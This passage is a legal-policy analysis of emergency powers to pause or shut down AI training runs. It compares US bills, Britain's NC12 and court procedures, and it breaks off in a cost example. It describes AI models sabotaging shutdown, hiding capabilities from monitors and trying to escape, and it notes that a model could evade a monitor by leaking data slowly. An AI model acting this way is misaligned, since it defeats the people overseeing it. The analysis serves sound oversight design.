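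The wait could last 45 days, longer than the whole training run on the example cluster. After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days of the suit. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, the court considers whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for the order, so a judge who would have decided differently may still have to leave it in place.

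Some provisional orders would never reach a court. If the Secretary stops a training run for 45 days and then lets the order lapse, there is no final order for the company to challenge before a judge. The government could therefore avoid judicial review of an order based on poor evidence by letting it lapse. The company would have had an administrative hearing, but before the Secretary or a hearing officer the Secretary chose.

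The government, by contrast, could go to court on the first day. If a company disobeyed a provisional order or was about to, the Attorney General could ask the same district court to enforce it, and the court would have to issue an injunction or restraining order without requiring the government to show irreparable harm. A judge might therefore have to order a company on day 2 to comply with a provisional order that the judge could not examine until much later. Under Rule 65, the judge who issues a restraining order also hears the objections to it.

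A company would have to obey an order to stop even if it was sure the Secretary had made a mistake. The bill allows a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an order.

Supporters can fairly argue that judges are poorly placed to second-guess a technical emergency in its first week, and that a court that suspended a correct order could not undo the result. These are reasons to limit judicial review of emergency orders rather than bar it, either by setting a demanding standard of review or by keeping the order in force while the court considers it. The bill already does both for final orders.

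The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It would also displace some state laws. The Office of Lori Trahan gives California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples, so an attorney general would probably lose the option of using a company's state-mandated safety framework to act against a training run.

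### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has already occurred, though the bill's sponsors, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, present it as a way to act before a disaster. Their announcement, the Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers to slowing or shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The Secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

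This sounds as if it would always come too late, but the list of covered incidents is broad:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

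Only the item about deaths and damage requires anyone to have been hurt. A model that hid its activity from a monitor would be enough, without any need to estimate what might happen next. The AI Kill Switch Act is easier to use than the FRONTIER Act in this respect, because the official in the night-time case could point to an event already recorded in the logs, which is usually easier to prove than a forecast of 50 casualties.

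The bill's exclusion for incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" is open to dispute. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill limits the term to tests in a controlled environment but does not define other structured testing. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), an opinion piece from August, opens by citing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as the reason for the bill. OpenAI could have argued that those agents were in a structured test because they started in one. The better reading is that a test stops being structured once the agents are on somebody else's servers, but a company facing a shutdown order would have a strong incentive to dispute that.

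The bill also covers fewer companies than the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which has no minimum revenue. The developer must have used more than $100 million worth of computing power on the system, and the company must offer such technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A well-funded company that had trained a very capable model but not yet sold anything would not be covered.

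Lieu mainly objects that existing powers are too blunt. He wrote that the June directive against Anthropic left the government with "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". His bill would let the Secretary order a company to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down. The action would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

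Lieu describes this as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", but the bill's text does not require the Secretary to try a milder measure before a harsher one. A longer list of graduated measures appears in a separate provision on what the Secretary must consider when writing rules about the controls companies have to maintain. These measures include slowing inference, reducing computing power, removing one capability and switching to an earlier version of the system.

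The list of actions the Secretary could order does not include training. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary might argue that a pause in training was a proportionate response. An order to stop inference might also halt some training, because reinforcement learning depends on running the model. It would have much less effect on pretraining, the earlier phase when the model is only learning to predict its training data.

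The bill is stronger on what happens after a company receives an order. As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the technical records a running system produces. Both sides would need those records to argue properly about what the model had done, and a mistaken order could not be undone without the weights. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent duty to preserve evidence. The bill also requires the company to tell users how the order affects them and to confirm to the Secretary that it has complied, which the Secretary must then verify by audit, inspection or some other forensic check.

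### A shutdown with no end date

A company has very little time to object under the AI Kill Switch Act. Suppose the order arrives at noon on Monday:

- **Wednesday noon:** the company's last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile.
- **The following Monday noon:** the Secretary's five days run out, if the company asked at the last moment. No answer counts as a refusal.
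- **Day 60:** the company's last chance to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

Two days gives a company little time to find out what its system did and prove it. But nothing in the bill requires the company to wait for the Secretary before going to court. It could file with the appeals court on Monday afternoon and reach a judge more than six weeks earlier than under the FRONTIER Act. However, the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. An appeals court also normally works from the agency's written record and does not hear witnesses, so the company's engineers might never get to explain the logs at an adversarial hearing.

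The Secretary can impose a penalty of up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order, but only after reasonable notice and an opportunity to be heard. The bill gives no such opportunity before or after the shutdown itself, which could easily cost a large AI company more than the fine.

The order also has no expiry date, and the bill contains no procedure for lifting it. If the company fixed the fault on day 70, it would be too late to ask the Secretary to reconsider or to go to court. The Secretary could still withdraw the order, and a sensible one presumably would, but the bill would not require it. If the Secretary takes no further action, an order under the FRONTIER Act ends by day 45, while a company shut down under the AI Kill Switch Act stays shut down.

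### Britain's "last-resort powers"

Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled NC12 as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI, and eleven other MPs supported it, including Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* gives the text as it stood in early June 2026, before the House of Commons had considered it.

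NC12 would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State the power to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys, in an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State would not have this power until ministers wrote those regulations, and they could decide not to, because NC12 says only that regulations "may confer" it.

Under NC12, such an emergency exists only if the Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, NC12 requires something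 to have gone wrong already, but it also requires a forecast of disaster, which the American bill does not.

The shutdown power would apply only to an AI system that its operators have made available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A model still in training would not normally qualify. This is odd, because other parts of NC12 cover training. Data centres used for training would have to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown direction and take part in regular emergency exercises. Ministers would have to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of emergencies, including the development of AI that could escape human oversight. But if an unreleased model in a British data centre were the problem, the Secretary of State could not use the shutdown power until a released model was involved.

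The only fixed deadline after a shutdown is for involving Parliament. Within seven days, the Secretary of State must lay a report before Parliament with the direction and the reasons for it, and must take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The direction has no expiry date. Before a data centre could reopen, its operator would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another, but there would be no deadline for anyone to agree that it had done so.

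NC12 gives some operators a right to apply to the High Court, but it would not help most of them. The right belongs to a separate set of powers, which let the Secretary of State close premises or turn off systems when someone is breaking, or may be about to break, the rules on preparedness. An operator subject to those powers must get written reasons and be told of its right to apply to the court, which can confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. The text does not attach this right to the shutdown direction itself, so an operator that obeyed the direction at once would have weaker legal protection than one whose failure to prepare had led officials to come in and turn off the machines.

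An operator that obeyed the direction could still ask for judicial review, the ordinary procedure by which English courts examine mainly whether a minister has acted lawfully. It would normally have to apply promptly and within three months. It could ask the court to suspend the direction in the meantime, but compensation is hard to get. If Parliament wanted the High Court to examine the substance of a shutdown as well, it could easily extend the route already in the text.

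Sobel argued that Britain needed the power because it was unprepared. In remarks quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, he compared the potential harm from a superintelligent AI beyond human control to that of a nuclear strike, and called the gap between such threats and the country's readiness "untenable". Supporters later took a version of the proposal to the House of Lords. The government rejected it in September 2026, saying that the same AI systems would remain available elsewhere.

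The government's objection is strong against some uses of the power. Most of the leading models run in data centres in several countries, and a British direction would not stop a model on American servers from attacking a British hospital. The direction might also remove tools the hospital's defenders were using. The Hamburg data protection authority had a similar reason for not acting alone against Meta.

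The objection is much weaker if the dangerous activity is on machines in Britain. Suppose agents in a data centre outside London are breaking into the electricity network. Other copies of the same model may be running harmlessly in Virginia, but that is no reason to leave the agents near London connected. The objection is also weak for a training run, which exists only on the cluster running it. The government's argument is therefore a stronger objection to NC12's focus on widely available systems than to an emergency power to isolate one cluster.

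### The proposals beside Rule 65

The table compares the main features of each proposal with those of a TRO. The FRONTIER Act column describes the provisional order except where noted.

| | TRO under Rule 65 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Issuer** | Federal judge | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State, if regulations grant the power |
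| **Trigger** | Specific facts, sworn if there is no notice, showing immediate and irreparable injury | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that a released AI system contributed to a compromise posing catastrophic risk |
| **Notice** | Expected, unless the applicant justifies doing without it | Required, with a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time | None required | None required before a shutdown direction |
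| **Duration** | Up to 14 days, with one extension of the same length unless the other side agrees to more | Up to 45 days; final orders last 90 days and are renewable | No expiry date | No expiry date |
| **First hearing** | At the earliest possible time; the restrained party can seek one on two days' notice | Within 30 days of the company's request | None guaranteed; the Secretary must answer a petition within five days | None provided |
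| **First court review** | A judge decides from the start | Only after a final order, except on constitutional claims | Available at once, and until day 60 | High Court route for the enforcement powers only; otherwise judicial review |
| **Training covered** | Only if the applicant has a legal claim against it | Yes, with some doubt before a model passes 10²⁶ operations | Not named | Only as a side effect of closing a data centre |

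In the night-time case, the FRONTIER Act would help the official most. The Secretary of Commerce could order the company by morning to pause that one training run, if the model had passed the computing threshold and the log entries gave reason to fear harm on a very large scale. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the official would need less evidence of future harm but would have to persuade a different Secretary that an order about inference and user access could apply to a model in training. NC12 would help only if the model was already available to the public.

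Each American bill lacks a safeguard that the other has. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order expires unless the government justifies it again, but the company can be kept out of court for up to 45 days. The AI Kill Switch Act lets the company go to court immediately, but an order can last indefinitely unless the court intervenes. Congress could combine the expiry with the early access to court without delaying either Secretary's initial order, since both safeguards apply only after an order is issued.

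## Choosing who issues the order

The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and NC12 would all have a member of the government issue the emergency order, whereas under Rule 65 a judge does. American law has other emergency powers that lie somewhere in between, and the choice comes down to three designs:

- A judge issues the order after an official applies for it.
- An official issues the order and must persuade a judge to confirm it soon afterwards.
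- An official issues the order, and it stands unless the company gets it overturned.

In the night-time case, the company might receive much the same order at about the same hour under any of these arrangements. They differ most if no one takes further action. An order that a judge issued or had to confirm would then lapse within days or weeks, and the training run could restart. If the company had to seek review, the order could continue for as long as the statute allowed.

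### A judge decides first

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 allows the US president to seek a court order suspending a strike or lockout that endangers the country. In late September 2002, employers locked 10,500 dockworkers out of 29 West Coast ports. President George W. Bush appointed a board of inquiry on 7 October, and it reported the next day that the two sides would not settle within a reasonable time. The government sued that day. A few hours later, Judge William Alsup heard the government, the employers and the union, and granted a TRO.

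Alsup (2002) gave the reasons in full in *United States v. Pacific Maritime Association*. Under the Act, the judge had to answer only two questions: whether the lockout affected a substantial part of an industry, and whether it would imperil national health or safety if it continued. The government submitted declarations from five cabinet secretaries on subjects ranging from rotting fruit to military supplies, and nobody contradicted them.

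The union argued that the government had colluded with the employers and that the lockout was about to collapse anyway. Alsup rejected the first argument as speculative and irrelevant to the two questions, and the second because nobody could know when the lockout would end.

The order started an 80-day cooling-off period, according to the Los Angeles Times' *West Coast Ports Ordered to Reopen*. If there was no settlement after 60 days, the board would report again and the union's members would vote on the employers' latest offer. If they rejected it, the standoff could resume after the 80 days. The two sides eventually agreed on a contract, and the injunction ended on 18 December.

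The best reason to have a judge decide first is that judges are independent. Five weeks before the midterm elections, leading Democrats accused Bush of siding with management. Alsup declined to examine the president's motives, but he did check that the ports mattered and that closing them was doing serious damage. An AI company that suspected a political motive would at least have a judge check the factual grounds for the order before it had to stop anything.

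Judges are weaker on expertise. A judge can see why closing 29 ports is harmful without special knowledge, but one reading AI training logs at night would depend on experts, probably only the government's. Secrecy is a smaller problem because courts can seal papers and hear sensitive evidence in private, though a judge's staff may need security clearances to help with it.

### How quickly judges can act

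Courts have ways to handle urgent applications quickly, although people who prefer an official usually say that judges are too slow. Many courts assign a duty judge to urgent applications for a set period, so lawyers know whom to call when no judge has the case yet. The federal trial court in Manhattan rotates this job among its judges, and England's High Court keeps a judge on call outside office hours. US federal magistrate judges, who handle much of the courts' preliminary work, can approve a search warrant by telephone.

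*A.A.R.P. v. Trump* is a good test of how fast the system can go. In April 2025 the US government was preparing to deport a group of Venezuelans held in Texas under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798. It said they belonged to a gang, Tren de Aragua. On 17 April a federal trial judge refused a first request for TRO. The U.S. Supreme Court's *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025) records what happened next, in Texas time:

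- **12:34 a.m., 18 April:** the detainees' lawyers apply for an emergency TRO, saying that officials have told detainees they will leave that night or the next day.
- **12:48 p.m.:** the lawyers ask the judge to rule, or at least hold a conference, by 1:30 p.m.
- **3:02 p.m.:** with no ruling, they appeal. They also apply to the Supreme Court.
- **11:52 p.m.:** the Supreme Court orders the government not to remove any of the detainees.

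The Supreme Court acted less than eight hours after receiving the application. It had reason to hurry, because the government had told another court that it reserved the right to start removals after midnight. Once the detainees were in a foreign prison, the government might have argued that no American court could help them. The justices later received evidence suggesting that officials had driven detainees to an airport that afternoon and then brought them back.

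The trial judge had planned to give the government 24 hours to respond. In May the Supreme Court held that leaving such an urgent request unanswered for 14 hours and 28 minutes had the practical effect of refusing it. If courts treated an AI emergency the same way, an official whose application went unanswered that long could go to a higher court.

Alito (2025) made a serious argument in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* that the Supreme Court acted too fast. He objected that it had ruled on one side's papers, with little factual support, before the lower courts had finished and without explaining itself. The lack of explanation would be a problem in an AI case, because a company cannot correct a mistake about its logs if the order does not identify the entries that caused concern. Even a hurried judge can write the short statement of reasons that Rule 65(b) requires.

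The consequences of a mistake would also differ. If the Supreme Court had misjudged the danger, the government would have had to hold some detainees longer. A mistaken order against a training run could leave thousands of expensive machines idle, so a judge would have more reason to wait for the company's reply.

When *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025) returned to the Fifth Circuit, Judge James Ho raised the practical difficulty of having trial judges available overnight. He complained that the Supreme Court had counted the district court's response time from 12:34 a.m., and wrote that "this is a district court—not a Denny's", referring to the all-night diner chain. If trial judges had to be available around the clock, he said, Congress should pay for the staff.

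Ho is right that an official should not have to depend on a judge being awake, but AI emergencies would be rare enough for a few judges to cover. The court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign spies is a precedent. The Chief Justice designates 11 district judges to serve on it, and at least three must live within 20 miles of Washington, under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Judges on a similar panel for AI could take turns on call, with help from staff with security clearances and a technical adviser the panel had chosen in advance.

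Going to a judge would then add perhaps an hour or two. The official would spend most of the time before that getting the engineer's statement and working out what the logs meant, which a careful Secretary would also have to do.

### An official acts and a judge confirms

Sometimes even a couple of hours would be too long. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) normally requires a judge's approval before the government can wiretap a suspected foreign agent, but in an emergency it lets the Attorney General authorise the surveillance before a judge approves it. The Attorney General must have a judge informed at the time and apply for approval as soon as practicable, within seven days at most. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the surveillance ends if the judge refuses, or after seven days without approval.

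FISA also penalizes the government for acting on a weak case. If no judge approves the surveillance, the government generally cannot use what it learned in any court or agency proceeding. The Attorney General can allow some other uses if the information points to a threat of death or serious injury. An AI law could include a similar rule: if a judge refused to confirm a pause, the government could not fine the company based on logs it had obtained under the order. This would make declaring an emergency much less useful to an official who mainly wanted to look through a company's records, with little effect on officials who had good evidence.

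Section 303 of the Clean Air Act combines this design with one in which the agency asks a judge first. When pollution presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment", the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can ask a court to stop it immediately. The EPA may issue its own order only if a lawsuit cannot ensure prompt protection. It must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm that its information is accurate. The order takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days. If the EPA sues within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court allows, under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*.

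*Part 1*, a George Washington University history of section 303, shows that the first version, from 1970, let the EPA sue but not issue orders itself. Even so, the process worked quickly. In November 1971, during a dangerous build-up of air pollution in Birmingham, Alabama, the EPA obtained a TRO against 23 industrial companies. The judge lifted it about a day later, after the weather had changed.

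In 1977 Congress let the EPA act without a court order, but only for 24 hours, or 48 if it sued. Congress raised the limit to 60 days in 1990. FISA's emergency period also began at 24 hours, and Congress extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. The time an official can act alone seems to be easier to lengthen than to shorten, so Congress should set a short limit when it first creates an AI power. A 60-day limit would be about twice as long as the 29-day training run on the example cluster.

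A judge who reviews an existing order may also be less independent than one who decides whether to issue it. By the time of the hearing, an official has declared a catastrophe possible and the machines are off. The judge would have to take responsibility for turning them back on, and may prefer to let the order run a little longer. Congress could reduce this effect by requiring the government to prove its case as if no order existed.

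### An official acts and the company objects

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can immediately ground a pilot or an airline by suspending or revoking their certificate. The U.S. Code requires the FAA's order to include the findings of fact behind it. The holder has to surrender the certificate before contesting the order.

The holder can raise two objections. One is that there is no emergency, so the order should not have taken effect before a hearing. The holder has two days to raise this with the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and is independent of the FAA. The NTSB must rule within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the order is on hold during the appeal, under the U.S. Code (2020).

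The holder can also appeal the order itself within ten days. An NTSB judge must complete a hearing on the appeal within 30 days, with witnesses and cross-examination, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*.

Separating these objections makes sense for AI because arguing over whether a model is dangerous might take a month, but a reviewer could decide within days whether the danger is imminent enough that the run has to stop in the meantime. Aviation did not always have this quick check. The NTSB's *Practice and procedures* explains that the FAA's finding of an emergency was not open to any administrative review until April 2000.

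The AI Kill Switch Act has the same pair of deadlines. But neither it nor the FRONTIER Act provides for a reviewer like the NTSB, which knows the subject and did not issue the order. Congress would have to create such a body for AI or give the job to an existing one.

This design makes good use of an agency's expertise, since an agency can employ engineers who already know the company's systems. The agency can also act on secret intelligence without first deciding how to present it in court. If a company checks its logs and agrees that it should stop, nobody has to spend a week preparing a case for a judge. And since nearly all the evidence is on the company's machines, it makes some sense to ask the company to produce it.

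When an order ends unless the government defends it, a company's resources and its willingness to object matter less. If the company had to object to end the order, a large AI company would have its objection ready within hours, but a small one might miss a two-day deadline while its only experienced engineers were still finding out what had happened. Any company might also hesitate to challenge an agency whose approval it will need next month.

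### What due process allows before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without "due process of law", which normally means a hearing first. The Supreme Court set out a test for exceptions in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because officials could decide such cases on clear medical documents. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991) restated the test, a court weighs:

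- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much further safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and effort of those safeguards.

In the night-time case, the company's interest is the money it would lose while the machines sat idle. The risk of a mistake is considerable because only one engineer has interpreted the logs. A call to the company's lawyers or a second opinion would reduce that risk with little effort or delay. The government's interest in preventing a catastrophe is very large, but it justifies skipping only the safeguards that would take too long.

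*Doehr* shows that a judge's approval does not make up for a weak application. John DiGiovanni was suing Brian Doehr over an alleged assault and wanted to secure $75,000 against Doehr's house in case he won. His affidavit had five one-sentence paragraphs. A Connecticut judge approved the request two days later, and Doehr learned of it only after the sheriff had attached the house.

The Supreme Court found this unconstitutional. DiGiovanni had not claimed that Doehr was about to sell the house or do anything else that required the judge to act quickly. The judge also could not assess a fight from one man's brief account of it. The Court contrasted the fight with an unpaid debt, which documents can usually prove.

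An AI emergency would contain elements of both. A log can establish that a machine on the cluster contacted an outside server at 11:04 p.m., but whether the model was trying to escape is more like the question of who started the fight. An application that relied mainly on facts a log can establish would be safer in any of the three designs.

The closest precedent for an emergency order from an official is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981). The case concerned a 1977 law that required the Secretary of the Interior to stop work at a surface mine immediately if a federal inspection found a violation that put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. Congress had in mind the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, when a coal waste dam collapsed, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless.

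A trial court had blocked the immediate orders. It thought the law gave inspectors too little objective guidance, and pointed to three orders that had caused one company heavy losses before reviewers overturned them. It also held that the Secretary should answer a company's request for temporary relief within 24 hours, instead of the five days the law allowed.

The Supreme Court disagreed on every point. It held that protecting public safety in an emergency could justify acting before a hearing, and that the criteria were specific enough to limit the risk of mistakes. One criterion was whether a rational person would stay exposed to the danger for as long as it took to fix. The Court treated the three overturned orders as evidence that the review procedure worked, though it warned that a pattern of abuse might change the result. It kept the five-day limit because nobody had shown that a faster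 answer was feasible or that the wait had harmed anyone.

*Hodel* probably means that Congress could let an official pause a training run before a hearing, but it gives less support to the FRONTIER Act's limits on the courts. The Court approved the mining law partly because operators had both a prompt hearing and an opportunity for judicial review. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief immediately, get an answer within five days and go to court if the Secretary refused. The order also expired after 30 days unless there had been a public hearing at or near the mine. Under the FRONTIER Act, an AI company would usually have to wait for a final order before it could go to court.

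The ruling also concerned property, and the Constitution requires stronger safeguards for speech. A company ordered to shut down a chatbot might argue that the government was suppressing speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor seeking to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove the case there. Courts have not settled how far this reasoning extends to AI, and a pause in training is less like a restriction on speech than a ban on a public chatbot is. But a law that required the government to seek court confirmation would be more likely to survive such a challenge.

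Since the Constitution probably permits versions of all three designs, Congress can choose on other grounds. The sequence in section 303, with a time limit closer to the one from 1977, seems best for AI. The official would call the duty judge first. If waiting for the judge would risk the harm, the official could sign the order, which would lapse after two or three days unless a judge confirmed it. This would be almost as fast as the process in the 2026 bills, and the company would not have to depend on the Secretary to correct the Secretary's own mistake.

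### When the harm would take minutes

None of these procedures would help if a model could do the damage in ten minutes, because an official couldn't review the logs that quickly. Only the company's own staff or an automatic control could act in time, so any legal decision would have to be made beforehand.

Search warrants offer a partial precedent. In *United States v. Grubbs* (2006), a man had ordered an illegal videotape from an undercover postal inspector. Before the tape arrived, a magistrate judge approved a search of his house, on the condition that officers wait until someone had received the parcel and taken it inside. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of "anticipatory" warrant, provided there is good reason to think that the condition will be met and that the search will then find evidence.

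An AI order could work similarly. A judge might approve in advance an order requiring a company to cut a training cluster's outside connections immediately and save a checkpoint if a monitor recorded traffic from the cluster to any address outside an agreed list. The company would then notify the official and the court, and a hearing would follow within days.

The main advantage is that the judge could hear both sides before approving the order, during office hours and with experts present. Judges usually can't do this when they issue an order in an emergency. For example, the company could point out that a proposed trigger would go off whenever an engineer updated software, and the parties could fix the wording before it interrupted any training.

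However, the precedent has a serious gap. The postal inspectors in *Grubbs* were going to deliver the parcel themselves, so the judge could be confident that the condition would be met. An AI trigger would cover an event that may well be unlikely. Federal courts also decide only actual disputes, and a company that had done nothing wrong could argue that no dispute existed yet. Congress would probably have to make such triggers a regulatory requirement, subject to court review, unless the company agreed to the order.

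Stock exchanges already do something like this. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission has approved. The halt requires no finding of wrongdoing. Trading halted four times in March 2020 and resumed each time.

An index is easier to measure than a model's behaviour. A trigger for AI would have to be something a machine can record without interpretation, such as a forbidden connection or an unusual amount of data leaving the cluster. "An attempt to escape human control" would be useless as a trigger, because people would argue about whether one had occurred while the model kept running. But a capable model might learn to send data slowly enough to stay below a numerical limit. The company would usually run the monitor and have a reason to make it insensitive,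 so someone outside the company would need to test it.

A trigger sensitive enough to be useful would often raise false alarms. The burst of firewall alerts in the ROME case could have come from a misconfigured network, and an automatic control would have stopped the run either way. A pause for a harmless fault is tolerable if it lasts an hour, but not two weeks. The automatic stop should therefore last only long enough for an official to look at the records and call the duty judge, who could decide whether to keep the cluster isolated.

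## What must be shown before the order issues

The official in the night-time case might have a duty judge on the telephone by two in the morning. The judge may well believe that the engineer is honest but not know whether the engineer is right. American courts have a standard test for acting under this kind of doubt, which they developed for preliminary injunctions. Most apply much the same test to TROs.

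### How likely the harm has to be

The current version comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California, because they believed it injured whales and dolphins. The Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must establish four things:

- they are likely to win the case (lawyers say "succeed on the merits");
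- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of equities, meaning the hardship to each side, tips in their favour;
- the injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough if the applicant had a strong legal case. The Supreme Court called this too lenient and lifted two of the restrictions on the Navy, including a requirement to shut down its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

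The word "likely" causes trouble in an AI emergency. An official might honestly estimate a one-in-ten chance that a model will escape and do great damage before a hearing. Most people would want to pause the training for two days on those odds, but a one-in-ten harm is not "likely" in the ordinary sense.

In *Winter*, the Court thought it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years, with no documented injury to a marine mammal, and was not starting a new activity with completely unknown effects. A government lawyer would certainly quote this remark, because a large training run is much closer to a new activity of that kind. But the Court was discussing an environmental law meant to make agencies gather information before they act, so the remark may not carry much weight elsewhere.

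The Court also accepted senior officers' predictions that the restrictions would spoil their exercises. The appeals court had dismissed those predictions as speculative, but the justices pointed out that predictions about an untried order nearly always are. They deferred to the officers on a military question, so a Secretary of Commerce predicting what an AI model will do next would have a weaker claim to deference.

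### The sliding scale

Some appeals courts use a sliding scale, which lets a strong showing on one part of the test make up for a weaker one on another. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore many of the leading AI companies, applicants who raise only "serious questions" about the merits can get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in their favour. The appeals courts have disagreed since *Winter* about whether this is allowed. According to *Preliminary Injunctions* (2023), a survey in the Houston Law Review, some kept the looser test, the Fourth Circuit gave up its own version, and the First Circuit avoided the question as late as 2021.

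The looser test would give the official only limited help, because even the Ninth Circuit requires irreparable harm to be likely. The test is most useful to an applicant who can prove the harm but is unsure about the law. The official is confident about the law but has trouble proving the harm.

In most lawsuits, the legal case and the harm are also separate questions. Whether the Navy should have written a fuller environmental report had little to do with how badly sonar hurts whales. Under a law against dangerous training, both questions would depend on how dangerous the model is. Congress could make the official's task easier by forbidding the risk itself, because showing that a serious risk probably exists is much easier than showing that a disaster will probably happen. The official would still have to satisfy the second part of *Winter* unless Congress changed that as well.

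### Government agencies and the ordinary test

The Supreme Court held in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) that an agency does not get an easier test just because it acts for the public. Starbucks had dismissed seven workers who were trying to unionise a shop in Memphis, and the National Labor Relations Board wanted a court to order their reinstatement while it pursued its own case against the company. The statute let a court grant any temporary relief it thought "just and proper". According to Mann's *Justices side with Starbucks in union organizing dispute*, lower courts had read this so generously that the Board got an injunction almost whenever it asked.

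Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for eight of the nine justices, required the Board to meet the four-part *Winter* test. The Board's preferred test required only a legal theory that was "substantial and not frivolous", and Thomas found it hard to imagine how the Board could ever lose under it. He accepted that Congress can tell courts to use a different test, and has done so in other statutes, but he found the phrase "just and proper" not clear enough to do that.

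Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that the case should go back to the lower court, but objected that Congress had meant the expert agency, not judges, to make the main decisions in labour disputes. Judges' lack of technical expertise would strengthen her argument in an AI case. It would also strengthen Thomas's worry, because a judge who cannot interpret the logs is likely to agree with any agency that sounds confident.

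If Congress let officials ask a court for "appropriate" emergency relief against an AI company, judges would apply *Winter* in full, including its requirement that irreparable harm be likely. A law meant to stop a catastrophe that has a one-in-ten chance of happening must therefore state plainly that judges may act when harm is less than likely. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by having the Secretary issue the order and requiring the court to enforce it without considering irreparable harm.

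### Posner's formula

Judge Richard Posner had offered a different way to think about the problem two decades before *Winter*. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, was deciding whether a maker of surgical staplers had to keep supplying a distributor it had dropped. He wrote that a judge who has to act on an incomplete record should choose the course that makes the expected cost of a mistake as small as possible. The judge should grant the injunction if, and only if:

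P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the applicant is right (in Posner's case, that the distributor would win at trial). Hp is the irreparable harm to the applicant if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. If the applicant has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the defendant has a 60 per cent chance, so the defendant's harm gets the greater weight. The judge adds any harm to third parties to the side it belongs on. This matters a great deal in an AI emergency, because most of the people a runaway model might hurt would not be parties to the case.

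Posner said that the formula only summarized the usual test and was not a new legal standard. Judge Luther Swygert, who dissented, expected lawyers to do calculations with it anyway. Unlike *Winter*, the formula sets no minimum for P, so even a small P will justify an order if Hp is large enough compared with Hd.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a training run uses 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computation, and that each costs $2.50 an hour to rent. A pause then wastes $250,000 an hour:

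- 100,000 × $2.50 × 48 hours = $12 million
- 100,000 × $2.50 × 1,080 hours (45 days) = $270 million

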